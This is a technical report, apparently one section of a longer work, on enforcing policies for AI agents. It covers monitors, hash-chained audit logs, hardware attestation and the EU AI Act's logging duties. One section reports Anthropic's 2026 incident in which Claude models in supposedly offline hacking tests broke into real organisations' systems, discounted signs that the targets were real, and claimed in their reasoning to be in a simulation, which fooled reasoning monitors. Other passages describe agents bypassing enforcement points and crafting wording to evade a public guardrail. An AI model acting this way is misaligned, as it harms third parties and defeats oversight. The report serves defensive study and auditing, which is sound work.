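always: user *u* requests deletion → within 30 days, every item of *u*'s data is deleted

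EnfGuard can order the deletion just before the deadline, provided the application has an interface through which it can do so.

| Rule | When is a breach certain? | A check that can only refuse actions | A check that can also delete data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside e-mail after reading customer data | When the e-mail leaves | Prevents the breach | Prevents the breach |
| Delete the data eventually | Never | Can neither detect nor prevent a breach | Can delete the data at any time |
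| Delete the data within 30 days | At the end of day 30 | Can detect a breach but not prevent it | Can delete the data before the deadline |

### Conditions on many decisions at once

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) use the term *hyperproperty* for a rule that applies to a whole set of runs. For example, a service agreement might require the average response time over all runs to be at most one second. A five-second delay is acceptable if enough other responses are fast, so checking that response alone cannot show whether the service meets the agreement.

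Some tests for discrimination also depend on many cases. Suppose an agent screens job applications and approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A for an interview, but only 42 of 100 from group B. The ratio of the approval rates is:

0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70

US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio of selection rates below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact in hiring and other employee selection, though not as proof of unlawful discrimination. The ratio can fall below 0.80 even when every decision follows the employer's rule. Suppose the rule requires five years of work without a break, and the agent has applied it correctly 200 times. A check on each application would compare the applicant's record with the rule and find no error. The rule could still disadvantage group B, for instance if more of its members had taken time off to raise children.

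Extra refusals can even create the problem, because ruling out more runs can break a hyperproperty, though it never breaks a safety property. If the agent had approved 48 applicants from group B, the ratio would have been 0.80. A new check that refused six of them because it couldn't confirm their employment dates, and refused nobody in group A, would lower the ratio to 0.70, even though each refusal complied with the employer's rules.

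A policy engine could keep a running count of approvals by group, just as it can keep a running total of refunds. If the employer treats its whole history of decisions as one long run, a minimum ratio becomes a rule about that run, so the theory doesn't rule out monitoring it. The difficulties are practical:

- The engine needs to know each applicant's group, and the employer may not have that information.
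- The ratio means little at first. One approval in group A and one refusal in group B give a ratio of zero.
- When the ratio falls too low, the count doesn't identify a decision to change. Group B would need six more approvals to reach 0.80, and choosing six people because of their group could itself be unlawful.

A low ratio should therefore lead to a review of the selection rule, and a statistical audit is the better tool for finding one. If both groups had the same true approval rate, a gap as large as that between 60 and 42 would arise by chance about once in 90 audits of this size. The audit is good evidence of a gap, but it doesn't establish that the true ratio is below 0.80, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.93.

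Testers can also submit the same application twice, changing only the details that indicate the applicant's group. This can reveal direct use of group membership before the agent handles real applications. It would not reveal the effect of the rule on career breaks, because both copies would have the same break. Someone also has to judge whether the job requires five unbroken years.

### False and missing facts

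*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) uses a program to determine whether a rule is enforceable in theory, given a list of the events that the monitor can observe, suppress or cause. The program cannot verify that list, so a technical expert must confirm that the application reports every relevant action. A legal expert must also confirm that the rule is an acceptable reading of the law. The guarantee also depends on accurate facts, as Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge for FORGE.

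Microsoft gives several examples of missing facts in its list of limitations for the Agent Governance Toolkit:

- An agent subscribes to a feed of market prices. The toolkit approves the subscription but doesn't inspect the messages that follow, so the agent may go on using old prices after the feed fails.
- A warehouse robot proposes to move to a permitted location. The toolkit approves the move, although a person is standing there.
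- An agent receives a credential for sending e-mail, finishes the task and keeps the credential during the next one. The toolkit doesn't track which credentials an agent holds, so an attacker who takes over the agent during the later task can send e-mail too.

Rewriting the rules would not help in any of these cases, because the toolkit lacks the data a better rule would need. Microsoft recommends adding other controls, such as a robot safety system and credentials that expire quickly.

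False information is also hard to notice, because the check runs normally and logs a plausible decision. An organisation can estimate how common it is by comparing the recorded facts for a random sample of past actions with an independent source. For example, staff could compare the purchase price in the refund log with the customer's original receipt. A second copy of the same database would not work, because it would contain the same errors.

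### Anthropic's offline tests that were online

As part of its safety testing, Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability with exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional company's systems. In 2026, it discovered that the internet connection had been open in four of these exercises, although the models had been told in the prompt that they had no internet access. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

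According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, knew about the open connection. Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the intrusion when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

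Both companies relied on the prompt's statement that there was no internet access, and their checks before the tests did not reveal that it was false. Trying to open an outside connection from each machine beforehand would probably have exposed the error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

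Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation and to monitor each run as it happens. It also asks them to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because a description can be false, and a model that relies on it may treat real systems as part of the exercise. For its internal tests, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks a tool call when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to leave it or unexpectedly gains internet access.

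Finding the incidents afterwards was also difficult. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added the fourth incident, from January 2026. The July search had missed it, and staff came across it while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

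Before the incidents, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Random sampling finds common errors but often misses rare ones. The three incidents found in July involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random 1 percent sample would have had only about a 6 percent chance of including any of the six. Searching for signs of the specific failure, such as public internet addresses, is much more likely to find rare cases.

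In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Its September assessment concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. METR's independent investigation is valuable because Anthropic was assessing its own models.

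A check can fail if it relies on statements by the system it governs. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run. The monitors would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and the monitors accepted this. A record of the machine's network connections would have been better evidence, because the model's reasoning could not change it.

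### Actions that bypass the enforcement point

A check has no effect on an action that never reaches it, even if its rule is correct and its facts are accurate. Schneider warned that a ban on sending messages works only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending one, including ways hidden deep inside the program. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that bypasses the organisation's e-mail tool by writing its own function for sending e-mail. They wrote in March 2026 that most business agents could not run code so freely, but coding agents commonly can.

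Complete mediation has also failed in practice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies three failures, including an attack that extracted data through Microsoft Copilot and another that took over accounts at the Chinese company DeepSeek.

An enforcement point can also intercept every action and still block none. Microsoft describes a developer whose typo in a policy file silently disables every rule forbidding an action. The agent then runs unprotected until somebody notices. The log may look normal, since an operator would expect a long series of permitted actions from a well-behaved agent.

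Regular testing can catch this kind of error. An hourly test could try to e-mail a forbidden test address and raise an alarm if the message arrives. It should try every known route, because a refusal by the e-mail tool doesn't show that a message sent by a script would also be blocked. Such tests cannot cover routes that nobody has thought of.

Comparing independent records can reveal some actions that bypassed the check. Suppose the mail server sent 1,040 messages for an agent last week, but the enforcement point's log contains only 1,000 permitted e-mails. Either 40 messages bypassed the check or the log is incomplete, and both possibilities need investigation. A message sent through a web form would not appear in either record, so the organisation should also compare the log with its record of outgoing network traffic.

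### Services outside the organisation's control

In a formal analysis of when people may rely on AI systems, *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) states that a safeguard can block only events that the system controls. A company's check can prevent an agent from sending a customer list to a supplier, but it cannot control what the supplier does with the list after receiving it. Before the list is sent, the check can confirm that a contract forbids the supplier to resell the data, but not that the supplier will comply.

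Incoming information has the same problem. A company that supplies credit scores to a lender's agent may change its formula without changing the format of the scores. The lender's rule "approve above 650" would then run exactly as before but might approve quite different people.

Organisations can cover part of this gap with contracts that include a right to inspect the supplier's systems, and by running their own tests. The lender could submit the same 100 invented applicants every week and investigate any change in their scores. The company that shares a customer list could add a fictitious customer with a unique e-mail address to each supplier's copy. If advertising arrives at one of those addresses, the company knows which copy leaked. If none arrives, a supplier may still have used the data in ways that left no trace.

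### Duties to act

EnfGuard can enforce the deletion deadline because software can carry out a deletion. Many other duties, such as explaining a diagnosis to a patient or hearing an appeal against a decision, need a person. A policy engine can issue such a duty but can't perform it, as with the duty to notify a security officer in the example from Joshi and colleagues.

EnfGuard also cannot enforce a duty that nobody has entered in the system. If a customer asks for deletion by letter and nobody records the letter, EnfGuard will not act on the request, and the log will show no missed deadline, even after a year. An auditor can find such cases by sampling the incoming post and the complaints file and looking up each request in the system.

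Programs can do much of the audit for duties that the system did record. In *Monitoring the GDPR* (2019), Emma Arfelt, David Basin and Søren Debois translated parts of the GDPR into formal rules, checked a company's logs against them, and found violations. A program can check every log entry this way, whereas a human auditor would usually examine a sample.

A monitor with the power to act could satisfy a rule by creating a false record. Basin and colleagues consider the rule that a company may process personal data only with the person's consent. A monitor could satisfy this rule by adding a record of consent every time the company processes data, even if nobody had asked the person. The developers must therefore allow the monitor to stop the processing but never to add a record of consent.

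### Purpose

Data protection law often permits using data for one purpose and forbids the same use for another. To enforce such a rule, a program needs a precise definition of the purpose and a way to compare it with what the software does, as *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) points out.

Basin and colleagues built a tool that has developers declare the purpose of each function. For example, an events website might be allowed to use people's e-mail addresses only to display their profiles, and their subscriptions only to recommend events. The developer labels one function "profile" and another "recommendations". If the profile function tries to read someone's subscriptions, the tool returns a default value instead. The function can read the person's e-mail address if they have consented. Sixty students built this website's privacy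 controls once by hand and once with the tool. With the tool, they needed a third less time, and their applications were on average 64 percent less prone to privacy violations.

The tool compares labels but cannot confirm that they are true. If the "recommendations" function also builds advertising profiles, every read will still pass the check. An agent makes this harder because it may use the same data for several tasks in one conversation, and its statement of purpose is also generated text. An investigator can follow the data further by finding out which reports, messages and campaigns it ended up in and asking the staff who used them.

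The GDPR's rule of data minimisation, which limits organisations to the personal data they need for a purpose, raises a similar problem. Basin and colleagues state that observing individual runs is not enough to enforce it. Whether a decision needed someone's date of birth depends partly on whether the decision would have been the same without that date, and checking this requires another run for comparison. The 2018 survey, however, suggests that software may be able to enforce some aspects of the rule at run time. The two positions are compatible, because a check can withhold the date of birth once somebody has established that it is unnecessary. Testers can help establish this by running the same cases, perhaps 1,000 of them, with and without the date. If every result stays the same, the organisation has little reason to collect dates of birth.

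### Effects that appear later

Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit's log records what an agent attempted and whether the policy allowed it, but not whether the action had the intended result. In Microsoft's example, a web service reports success but returns outdated data, and the log contains only "action allowed, executed". Microsoft was developing checks that would run after an action and record its outcome as success, failure or unknown.

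A check at the moment of action can cover effects that appear within seconds, but many effects take much longer to appear. In the Utah acne pilot, a rule can confirm that a cream is on the approved list before the prescription goes out, but it cannot detect a rash that appears two weeks later. The company has to follow up with patients to learn about the rash, and a physician has to judge whether the cream caused it.

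Even careful follow-up may miss rare harms at first. If a treatment causes a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000, and all of the first 500 patients receive it, there is about a 61 percent chance that none of them has the reaction:

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

If none of those 500 patients had a serious event, that would therefore be good evidence against a common harm but weak evidence against a rare one. Follow-up has to continue past the pilot's early stages, and it helps to compare the results with those of similar patients whom physicians treated in the usual way.

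Wrongful refusals are even harder to find than harmful approvals. An employer can learn how the applicants it hired perform, but not how the applicants its agent rejected would have performed. If the agent consistently rejects good candidates, the records will still show only satisfactory employees and correctly applied rules. The employer could interview a small random sample of the rejected applicants, without telling the interviewers what the agent had decided, and count how many it would have wanted to hire.

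## Logs and proof that a check was applied

If those interviews turn up good candidates, the employer will want to know why the agent rejected them. By then the agent's conversation is over and the selection rules may have changed, so the employer has to rely on what the system recorded at the time. An auditor or court also needs a reason to trust that record, because the employer controls it.

### What a decision record has to contain

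A log entry such as "refund allowed, 12:03" is too thin for anyone to check. An outsider needs enough detail to work out the decision again from the start. For a $700 refund that needs a manager's approval, the record would look something like this:

| Field | Example | What an outsider could not settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The complete tool call: $700, order 12345, original card | What the agent proposed |
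| Identity | The refund agent, working for employee 2207 | Who was behind the request |
| Facts used | Order total $740, no earlier refunds, both from the order database | Whether the rule had the right inputs |
| Rule version | Hash of refund rules, version 8, and the engine's version | Which rules to apply |
| Evidence | Return receipt, accepted | Whether the required documents were there |
| Approver | Manager 0418, at 11:52, for this exact call | Whether someone with authority agreed |
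| Result | Allowed, then paid | Whether the refund went through |
| Time | 12:03:41 | What came first, and which rules were in force |

The evidence field should also hold the reasons for a rejection. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' VeriWeave system records whether a document was missing, outdated, unsigned or in conflict with another, so a reviewer can tell whether an attachment was forgotten or forged.

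A rule that depends on an agent's earlier steps requires more logging. Kaptein and colleagues describe each step by its type, input and output, and a full record would keep all three for every earlier step the rule depends on. An organization could save space by keeping only the running values, such as "highest sensitivity read: 2", but an auditor could then repeat the decision without being able to check how the system arrived at the 2.

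### Replaying a decision under the old rules

Suppose version 8 of the refund rules required approval above $500, and version 9, in force since June, requires it above $300. In September an auditor finds a $450 refund from April with no approval. It breaks the current rules but complied with the rules of its day. To check this, the auditor replays the decision:

1. Take the record and find the rule file whose hash matches the one in the record.
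2. Load that file into the same version of the policy engine.
3. Supply the recorded facts and the recorded time, not today's.
4. Compare the new verdict, and the rules that matched, with the record.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong, because an engine that looks up the order again may find a price that somebody has since corrected. For VeriWeave, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues add that the system must score evidence the same way as before and use the same threshold for accepting it.

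A matching verdict shows that the recorded facts and rules lead to the recorded decision, but not that the facts are true. A different verdict means that the record is incomplete or that someone has changed the record, the rules or the engine.

Rule files need both the date a law was published and the date it applies, because the two can be far apart. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, for example, were postponed by 16 months and now apply from 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). A replay that used the Act's publication date would wrongly show breaches of duties that did not yet apply.

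An organisation can also use old records to test draft rules, by running last year's logged requests through them and listing which ones would newly be allowed, refused or sent to review. For Cedar rules, a solver can already check every possible request, but only real records show how often each kind of request occurs.

### Chaining records with hashes

Replay is worthless if someone has edited the record. VeriWeave therefore links its records in a *hash chain*:

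*h*ᵢ = SHA256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *R*ᵢ)

Here *R*ᵢ is record number *i*, ‖ means "joined end to end", and SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into a 256-bit hash. Each hash depends on its record and the previous hash, and therefore on every earlier record.

Nobody can compute SHA-256 comfortably by hand, but a toy function shows the principle. Let *R*ᵢ be just the amount of the refund, start from *h*₀ = 0, and keep the last three digits of 7 × *h*ᵢ₋₁ + *R*ᵢ:

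| Record | Refund | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $450 | 7 × 0 + 450 = 450 | 450 |
| 2 | $700 | 7 × 450 + 700 = 3,850 | 850 |
| 3 | $120 | 7 × 850 + 120 = 6,070 | 070 |

Suppose an employee changes the second refund to $70. An auditor who recalculates that record's hash gets 7 × 450 + 70 = 3,220 and keeps the last three digits, 220, which don't match the stored 850. If the employee also replaces 850 with 220, the third record no longer matches, because its hash comes out as 660 instead of 070. If the employee deletes the second record instead, the third record's hash comes out as 270, which doesn't match either.

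With the toy function, a refund of $1,700 in the second record would also give 850, so that change would go unnoticed. A real hash function must not have this flaw, and there is no publicly known way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

### When someone controls the whole store

The employee can still change the third hash to 660. Every calculation then works again, and the false log is as consistent as the true one. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge that a chain alone cannot stop an attacker with full control of the store from rewriting all of it.

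To make such rewriting detectable, the shop could send the latest hash to its auditor every evening, where the attacker can't reach it. The auditor has 070 on file, recalculates the chain and gets 660, so the auditor can tell that someone has rewritten it. The hash reveals nothing useful about the customers, so the shop can share it freely. An attacker can still rewrite any records added since the shop last sent a hash, which here means up to a day's worth.

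A digital signature on each hash also works if the signing key is kept where the attacker cannot use it. If the signing service signs anything the log server sends, an attacker who controls that server can get a forged chain signed, so the service should not sign two different hashes for the same position in the chain.

Cutting off the end of a log is harder to detect. If the employee deletes the third record, the first two still form a valid chain that ends in 850, and the old signature on 850 is genuine. To notice the deletion, the auditor needs to know how many records there should be. All of these methods only reveal tampering, so the shop needs a copy elsewhere to recover the original entry.

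### Four claims about a log

Companies that advertise a "tamper-proof audit trail" may leave the impression that it proves their system complied. It can support at most the first of four separate claims:

| Claim | What supports it | How it can be false while the others look fine |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the log | A hash chain with outside checkpoints or protected signatures | Someone rewrote the records made since the last checkpoint |
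| The log is complete | Complete mediation, and comparison with independent records | The agent made a refund by a route that bypassed the check |
| The stated policy engine ran | Attestation | The operator ran a modified engine that wrote normal-looking records |
| The decision was right | Correct facts, a sound reading of the law, and human judgement where the rule needs it | The engine applied a bad rule exactly as written, much as Robodebt's software did |

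Numbering the records exposes a missing entry but not an action that never produced one.

### How trusted hardware vouches for a program

The third claim is hard to check from outside, because whoever runs the server can run any program on it. *Attestation* is a signed statement, usually from hardware, about which software was running. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot read or change from outside. The process has four steps:

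1. The hardware loads the program into the isolated area and computes a hash of it, called the *measurement*.
2. The program runs and passes the hardware a hash of the data it wants to vouch for, such as a request and its response, or the latest hash in a log.
3. The hardware signs both with a key that the operator cannot extract.
4. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the measurement with one calculated from the published program.

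The outsider has to trust the manufacturer, or the cloud provider where the provider supplies the environment.

### Three systems and their costs

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to tests before deployment. An auditor loads encrypted test questions into the trusted environment, and the model's developer loads the encrypted model. Neither receives the other's material. The environment runs the test and publishes the score with an attestation. Users can later get proof that the model answering them is the one that received that score.

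The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. By the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the trusted environment, $2.61 on a normal processor and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). The trusted environment therefore cost about 2.2 times as much as the normal processor and 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the second figure as 21.7, apparently by mistake, since that is the ratio between the normal processor and the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

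*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to attest to single responses. A developer runs a private agent inside a public program that contains a guardrail, which filters what the agent receives and sends. Each attestation covers that program and a hash of the user's message and the reply. In simulated attacks, verification caught all 10 changes to the guardrail's code and all 200 changes to an attestation or a reply.

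Responses and guardrail checks took 25 to 38 percent longer with trusted hardware than without it, and each attestation added about 0.1 seconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour, mostly because the trusted environment needs a machine with far more memory.

Jin and colleagues warn against calling such an attestation proof of safety. One of their guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 percent of unsafe content in their test. The guardrail's code is public, so a dishonest developer can look for wording that gets past it and still present a valid attestation. In the prototype, Llama Guard also ran on an outside service, so the attestation covers the program that called Llama Guard but not the Llama Guard model itself.

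*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) comes closest to an attested decision log. It is meant for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Before the agent reads any outside material, a planning model uses the user's request to list the tool calls it expects. A monitor then blocks any call that differs in any way from the next one on the list. A language model also judges whether disclosures of personal data comply with the GDPR or HIPAA. KNOX records every call and verdict, including blocked calls, in a hash chain with sequence numbers, and a single hardware attestation covers the whole run.

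Duddu and colleagues report an overhead below 1 percent, on top of that of the trusted hardware, which added as much as 7 percent in earlier benchmarks. Their figure also appears to leave out the judge's running time, since a reasoning model could hardly finish in the few hundredths of a second they count for the checks. Still, the result suggests that once a company runs its agent on such hardware, keeping an attested log adds little further overhead.

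| System | What the attestation covers | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | This test, run on this model, gave this score | 2.2 times a normal processor, about 48 times a GPU |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | This program, with its guardrail, produced this reply | 25–38% more time, 18.5 times the server price |
| KNOX | This monitor recorded these calls and verdicts in this order | Under 1%, plus the cost of the trusted hardware |

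### Which of the four claims attestation supports

Attestation directly supports the claim that the stated engine ran. If the signing key exists only inside the trusted environment, attestation also helps show that nobody altered the log, because the operator cannot sign a rewritten version.

Attestation is weaker evidence that every action was checked. A shop could send ten refunds a day through an attested engine and the rest through another server, and the ten attestations would still be genuine. The payment service could prevent this by refusing any refund that the attested engine has not signed.

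KNOX has a smaller version of the same problem. Its monitor cannot observe what a tool does internally, such as opening a network connection. In a test with 100 forbidden operations, the monitor alone stopped 74, and restrictions in the operating system stopped the rest. But KNOX sets those restrictions anew for each request, while the hardware's statement covers the system as it started. Duddu and colleagues concede that the statement cannot verify whether the restrictions were in place, yet they still write later in the paper that a regulator can confirm that the operating system enforced them. The earlier statement is the one to rely on until they close the gap, which they describe as future work.

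Attestation is not evidence that a decision was right. With one of the three agents that Duddu and colleagues tested, KNOX's judge allowed about 18 percent of the disclosures that broke privacy law. The log would record each of these as an attested, unaltered and properly ordered "allow".

The hardware can be attacked too. KNOX's guarantees exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the machine, and researchers have recently extracted secrets from trusted environments by inserting a device between the processor and its memory. A company that has to prove something to its regulator may own the machine, which would give it that physical access. Running the system in an independent data centre would reduce this risk.

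### The AI Act's logging duties

European law requires logs, but it requires much less than this. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as amended in July 2026. The duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so they would not cover an ordinary refund agent.

- *Article 12* requires that the system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by the provider (the company that supplies the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it).
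- *Article 19* requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- *Article 26(6)* puts the same duty on the deployer.

Providers must also give authorities access to the logs on a reasoned request.

Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For all other systems, it sets out the purposes the logs must serve but not the fields they must contain. A hiring system that logged "application 311, score 0.62, rejected" might well satisfy the article, but nobody could replay that decision without the applicant's data and the version of the rules. None of the three articles mentions rule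 versions, hash chains or any other protection against later changes by the company itself.

The minimum period for keeping logs is short for some purposes. A rejected applicant may not suspect discrimination until much later. The provider also has to keep its technical documentation for ten years, so the description of the system can still exist after every record of what it did has been deleted. The phrase "under their control" is unclear when a cloud company holds the logs. The provider and deployer may each argue that the duty is not theirs, so their contract should settle this in advance.

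### Unfinished standards

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (prEN 18229-1), covers which events to log, how long to keep the logs, and how to protect both the logs and privacy. It builds on an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970.

*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises an earlier version of the international draft. A system would log routine operation, automated monitoring and human interventions. Entries would include errors and how the system handled them, times, component names, and user IDs "where privacy permits". The draft offers a sample data structure but doesn't require any particular one, so two companies could follow it and still produce logs that need different software to replay. VDE's list of what the logs would contain doesn't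 include a rule version or an approver.

Neither standard is final. Smith (2026) noted in *Two standards, one architecture* that, in June 2026, the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had just gone out for comment. The iTeh Standards catalogue lists planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for *prEN 18229-1* and 14 June 2027 for *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the European edition of the international standard.

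According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews a published standard against the Act and then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the Act only after that citation. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission completed these steps for a quality management standard in October 2026. For the logging standard, it would have about six months between the planned publication and the December 2027 deadline.

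CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure, meant to save time, in which a draft that does well in the comment stage can skip the formal vote. The comments then go into the next version, so the first could be published with a known weakness. A company building a hiring system now would do better to design its records so that checks can be replayed than to wait for the final text.

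### Detailed logs and data protection

A record that lets an outsider repeat a decision contains much of the data the system held about the person. For a job applicant, that may include a career history, a health-related gap in employment and a date of birth. The log gathers data from several systems in one place, which makes it attractive to thieves. It can also be used to monitor staff, because it shows who approved what and how quickly.

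Data protection law still applies under the AI Act and can override the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. Under the GDPR, an organisation may keep personal data only for as long as it needs the data. People have a right to have their data deleted, except where a law obliges the organisation to keep it, so an employer can normally refuse to delete a required log entry during the first six months. After that, the employer needs its own justification for keeping the entry.

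Deletion also collides with the hash chain, because removing a record breaks every later link. The usual way round this is to chain a hash of each record instead of the record itself, as KNOX does:

*h*ᵢ = SHA256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ SHA256(*R*ᵢ))

The employer can then delete *R*ᵢ and keep its hash, and the chain still works. But a hash doesn't always hide what it came from. If the record held only a date of birth, anyone could hash all 36,500 or so dates of the past century and see which one matches. To prevent this, the employer can add a long random number to each record before hashing it, then delete that number along with the record.

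After the deletion, an auditor can confirm that a record existed at that point in the log but can no longer replay the decision. An employer could limit this loss by storing some facts in a reduced form from the start, such as "five years of unbroken work: no" instead of the full career history. The auditor could then check that the verdict followed from the rule and the stored fact, but would have to trust that the fact was correct. One reasonable compromise is to keep full records while an applicant can still bring a claim, restrict who may open them, and afterwards keep only the hash, the rule version and the verdict.

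## What written compliance records do and how they fail

An employer that has kept the rule version and the verdict can prove that its agent rejected an applicant for lacking five years of unbroken work. The applicant may still ask why the employer required five unbroken years. The log does not contain the reason, because the policy engine applied the rule without any data on the reasons for it. If an explanation exists, it is in a document that somebody wrote when the employer chose the rule.

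### The AI Act's documentary duties

The AI Act requires many such documents for high-risk systems. These systems are either used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, or part of products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts.

| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, testing against thresholds set in advance, and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, throughout the system's life |
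| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider | A file on the system's purpose, design, data, tests, limits and human oversight, complete before the system goes on sale |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Provider | Written procedures for design, testing, data and incidents, with the responsibilities of managers and staff |
| Record retention (Article 18) | Provider | Keeping these documents for ten years after the system goes on the market |
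| Fundamental-rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Some deployers | A description of how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it may harm, who oversees it and how people can complain |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Provider, sometimes with an outside body | Checking the system and its file against the Act, before signing a declaration that it complies |

Annex IV requires the provider to describe the system and set out its main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, what it optimises for, and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements. A company selling a hiring tool that marks applicants down for career breaks would therefore have to record why the tool does so. Test reports must be dated and signed by the person responsible.

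The provider also has limited freedom to describe what the system is for, because the "intended purpose" in the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke includes what the provider states in its sales materials. A company that documents its tool as a scheduling aid but advertises it as a way to find the best candidates has contradicted its own file.

For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, mainly assess some biometric systems and many regulated products. National authorities can later ask the provider for its file.

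Article 27 also applies only to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, so an ordinary private employer with a hiring tool doesn't have to write a fundamental-rights assessment. Most of the documents about the tool will come from its vendor, which may never have seen the employer's five-year rule.

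### Dates and exemptions

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) advises companies that the delay gives them more time but doesn't materially reduce the work.

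Some systems will be exempt from the duties for much longer. If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Selling a single unit before that date also exempts later units of the same design. In 2030, an employer could therefore lawfully use a hiring tool whose provider never had to write a technical file. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

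Smaller companies get a simplified form for the technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, and may scale their quality management to their size.

A provider may also conclude that a system with an Annex III purpose is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this conclusion before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the registration. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but an applicant who looks up the tool will see only that the provider claims an exemption, not why.

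### GDPR impact assessments and ISO/IEC 42001

The GDPR also requires organisations to carry out an assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Under Article 35, they must describe the processing, argue that it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk would remain despite these measures, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. Unlike the AI Act's assessment, this one can apply to a private employer that screens applicants automatically. A deployer that has to write both assessments may refer in one to the relevant parts of the other.

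ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard, published in 2023, for how an organisation manages AI as a whole. It requires a policy, named responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and regular management reviews. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the standard. The certificate covers the management system, so a certified company can still run a hiring agent with a bad rule if it followed its own risk assessment procedure. Certification also creates no presumption that the company complies with the EU AI Act, whereas following a harmonised European standard does.

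### What a document can hold that a check cannot

For the five-year rule, a useful record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Require five years of work without a break |
| Reason | New staff work alone from the first week |
| Rejected alternative | Five years in total, breaks allowed: "skills go out of date" |
| Rejected alternative | A practical test: "too expensive at $40 each" |
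| Evidence | Supervisors' ratings of 60 earlier recruits |
| Known risk | The rule excludes more people who took parental leave |
| Responsible | Head of recruitment |
| Review | After 200 decisions, or if a group's approval ratio falls below 0.80 |

An outsider can dispute every line of the written record. If none of the 60 recruits had taken a career break, their ratings are not evidence that people who took one perform worse. A $40 test may be cheap compared with losing a good candidate. The policy engine's log contains only the rule, the facts and the verdict, so it has no such reasoning to dispute.

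Rejected alternatives also matter in court. Under US employment law, an employer can defend a rule that disadvantages one group by showing that the job requires it. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Employers therefore have a reason to consider alternatives, but also a reason not to record them. Annex IV requires providers to explain their design choices but doesn't expressly require them to list the options they rejected.

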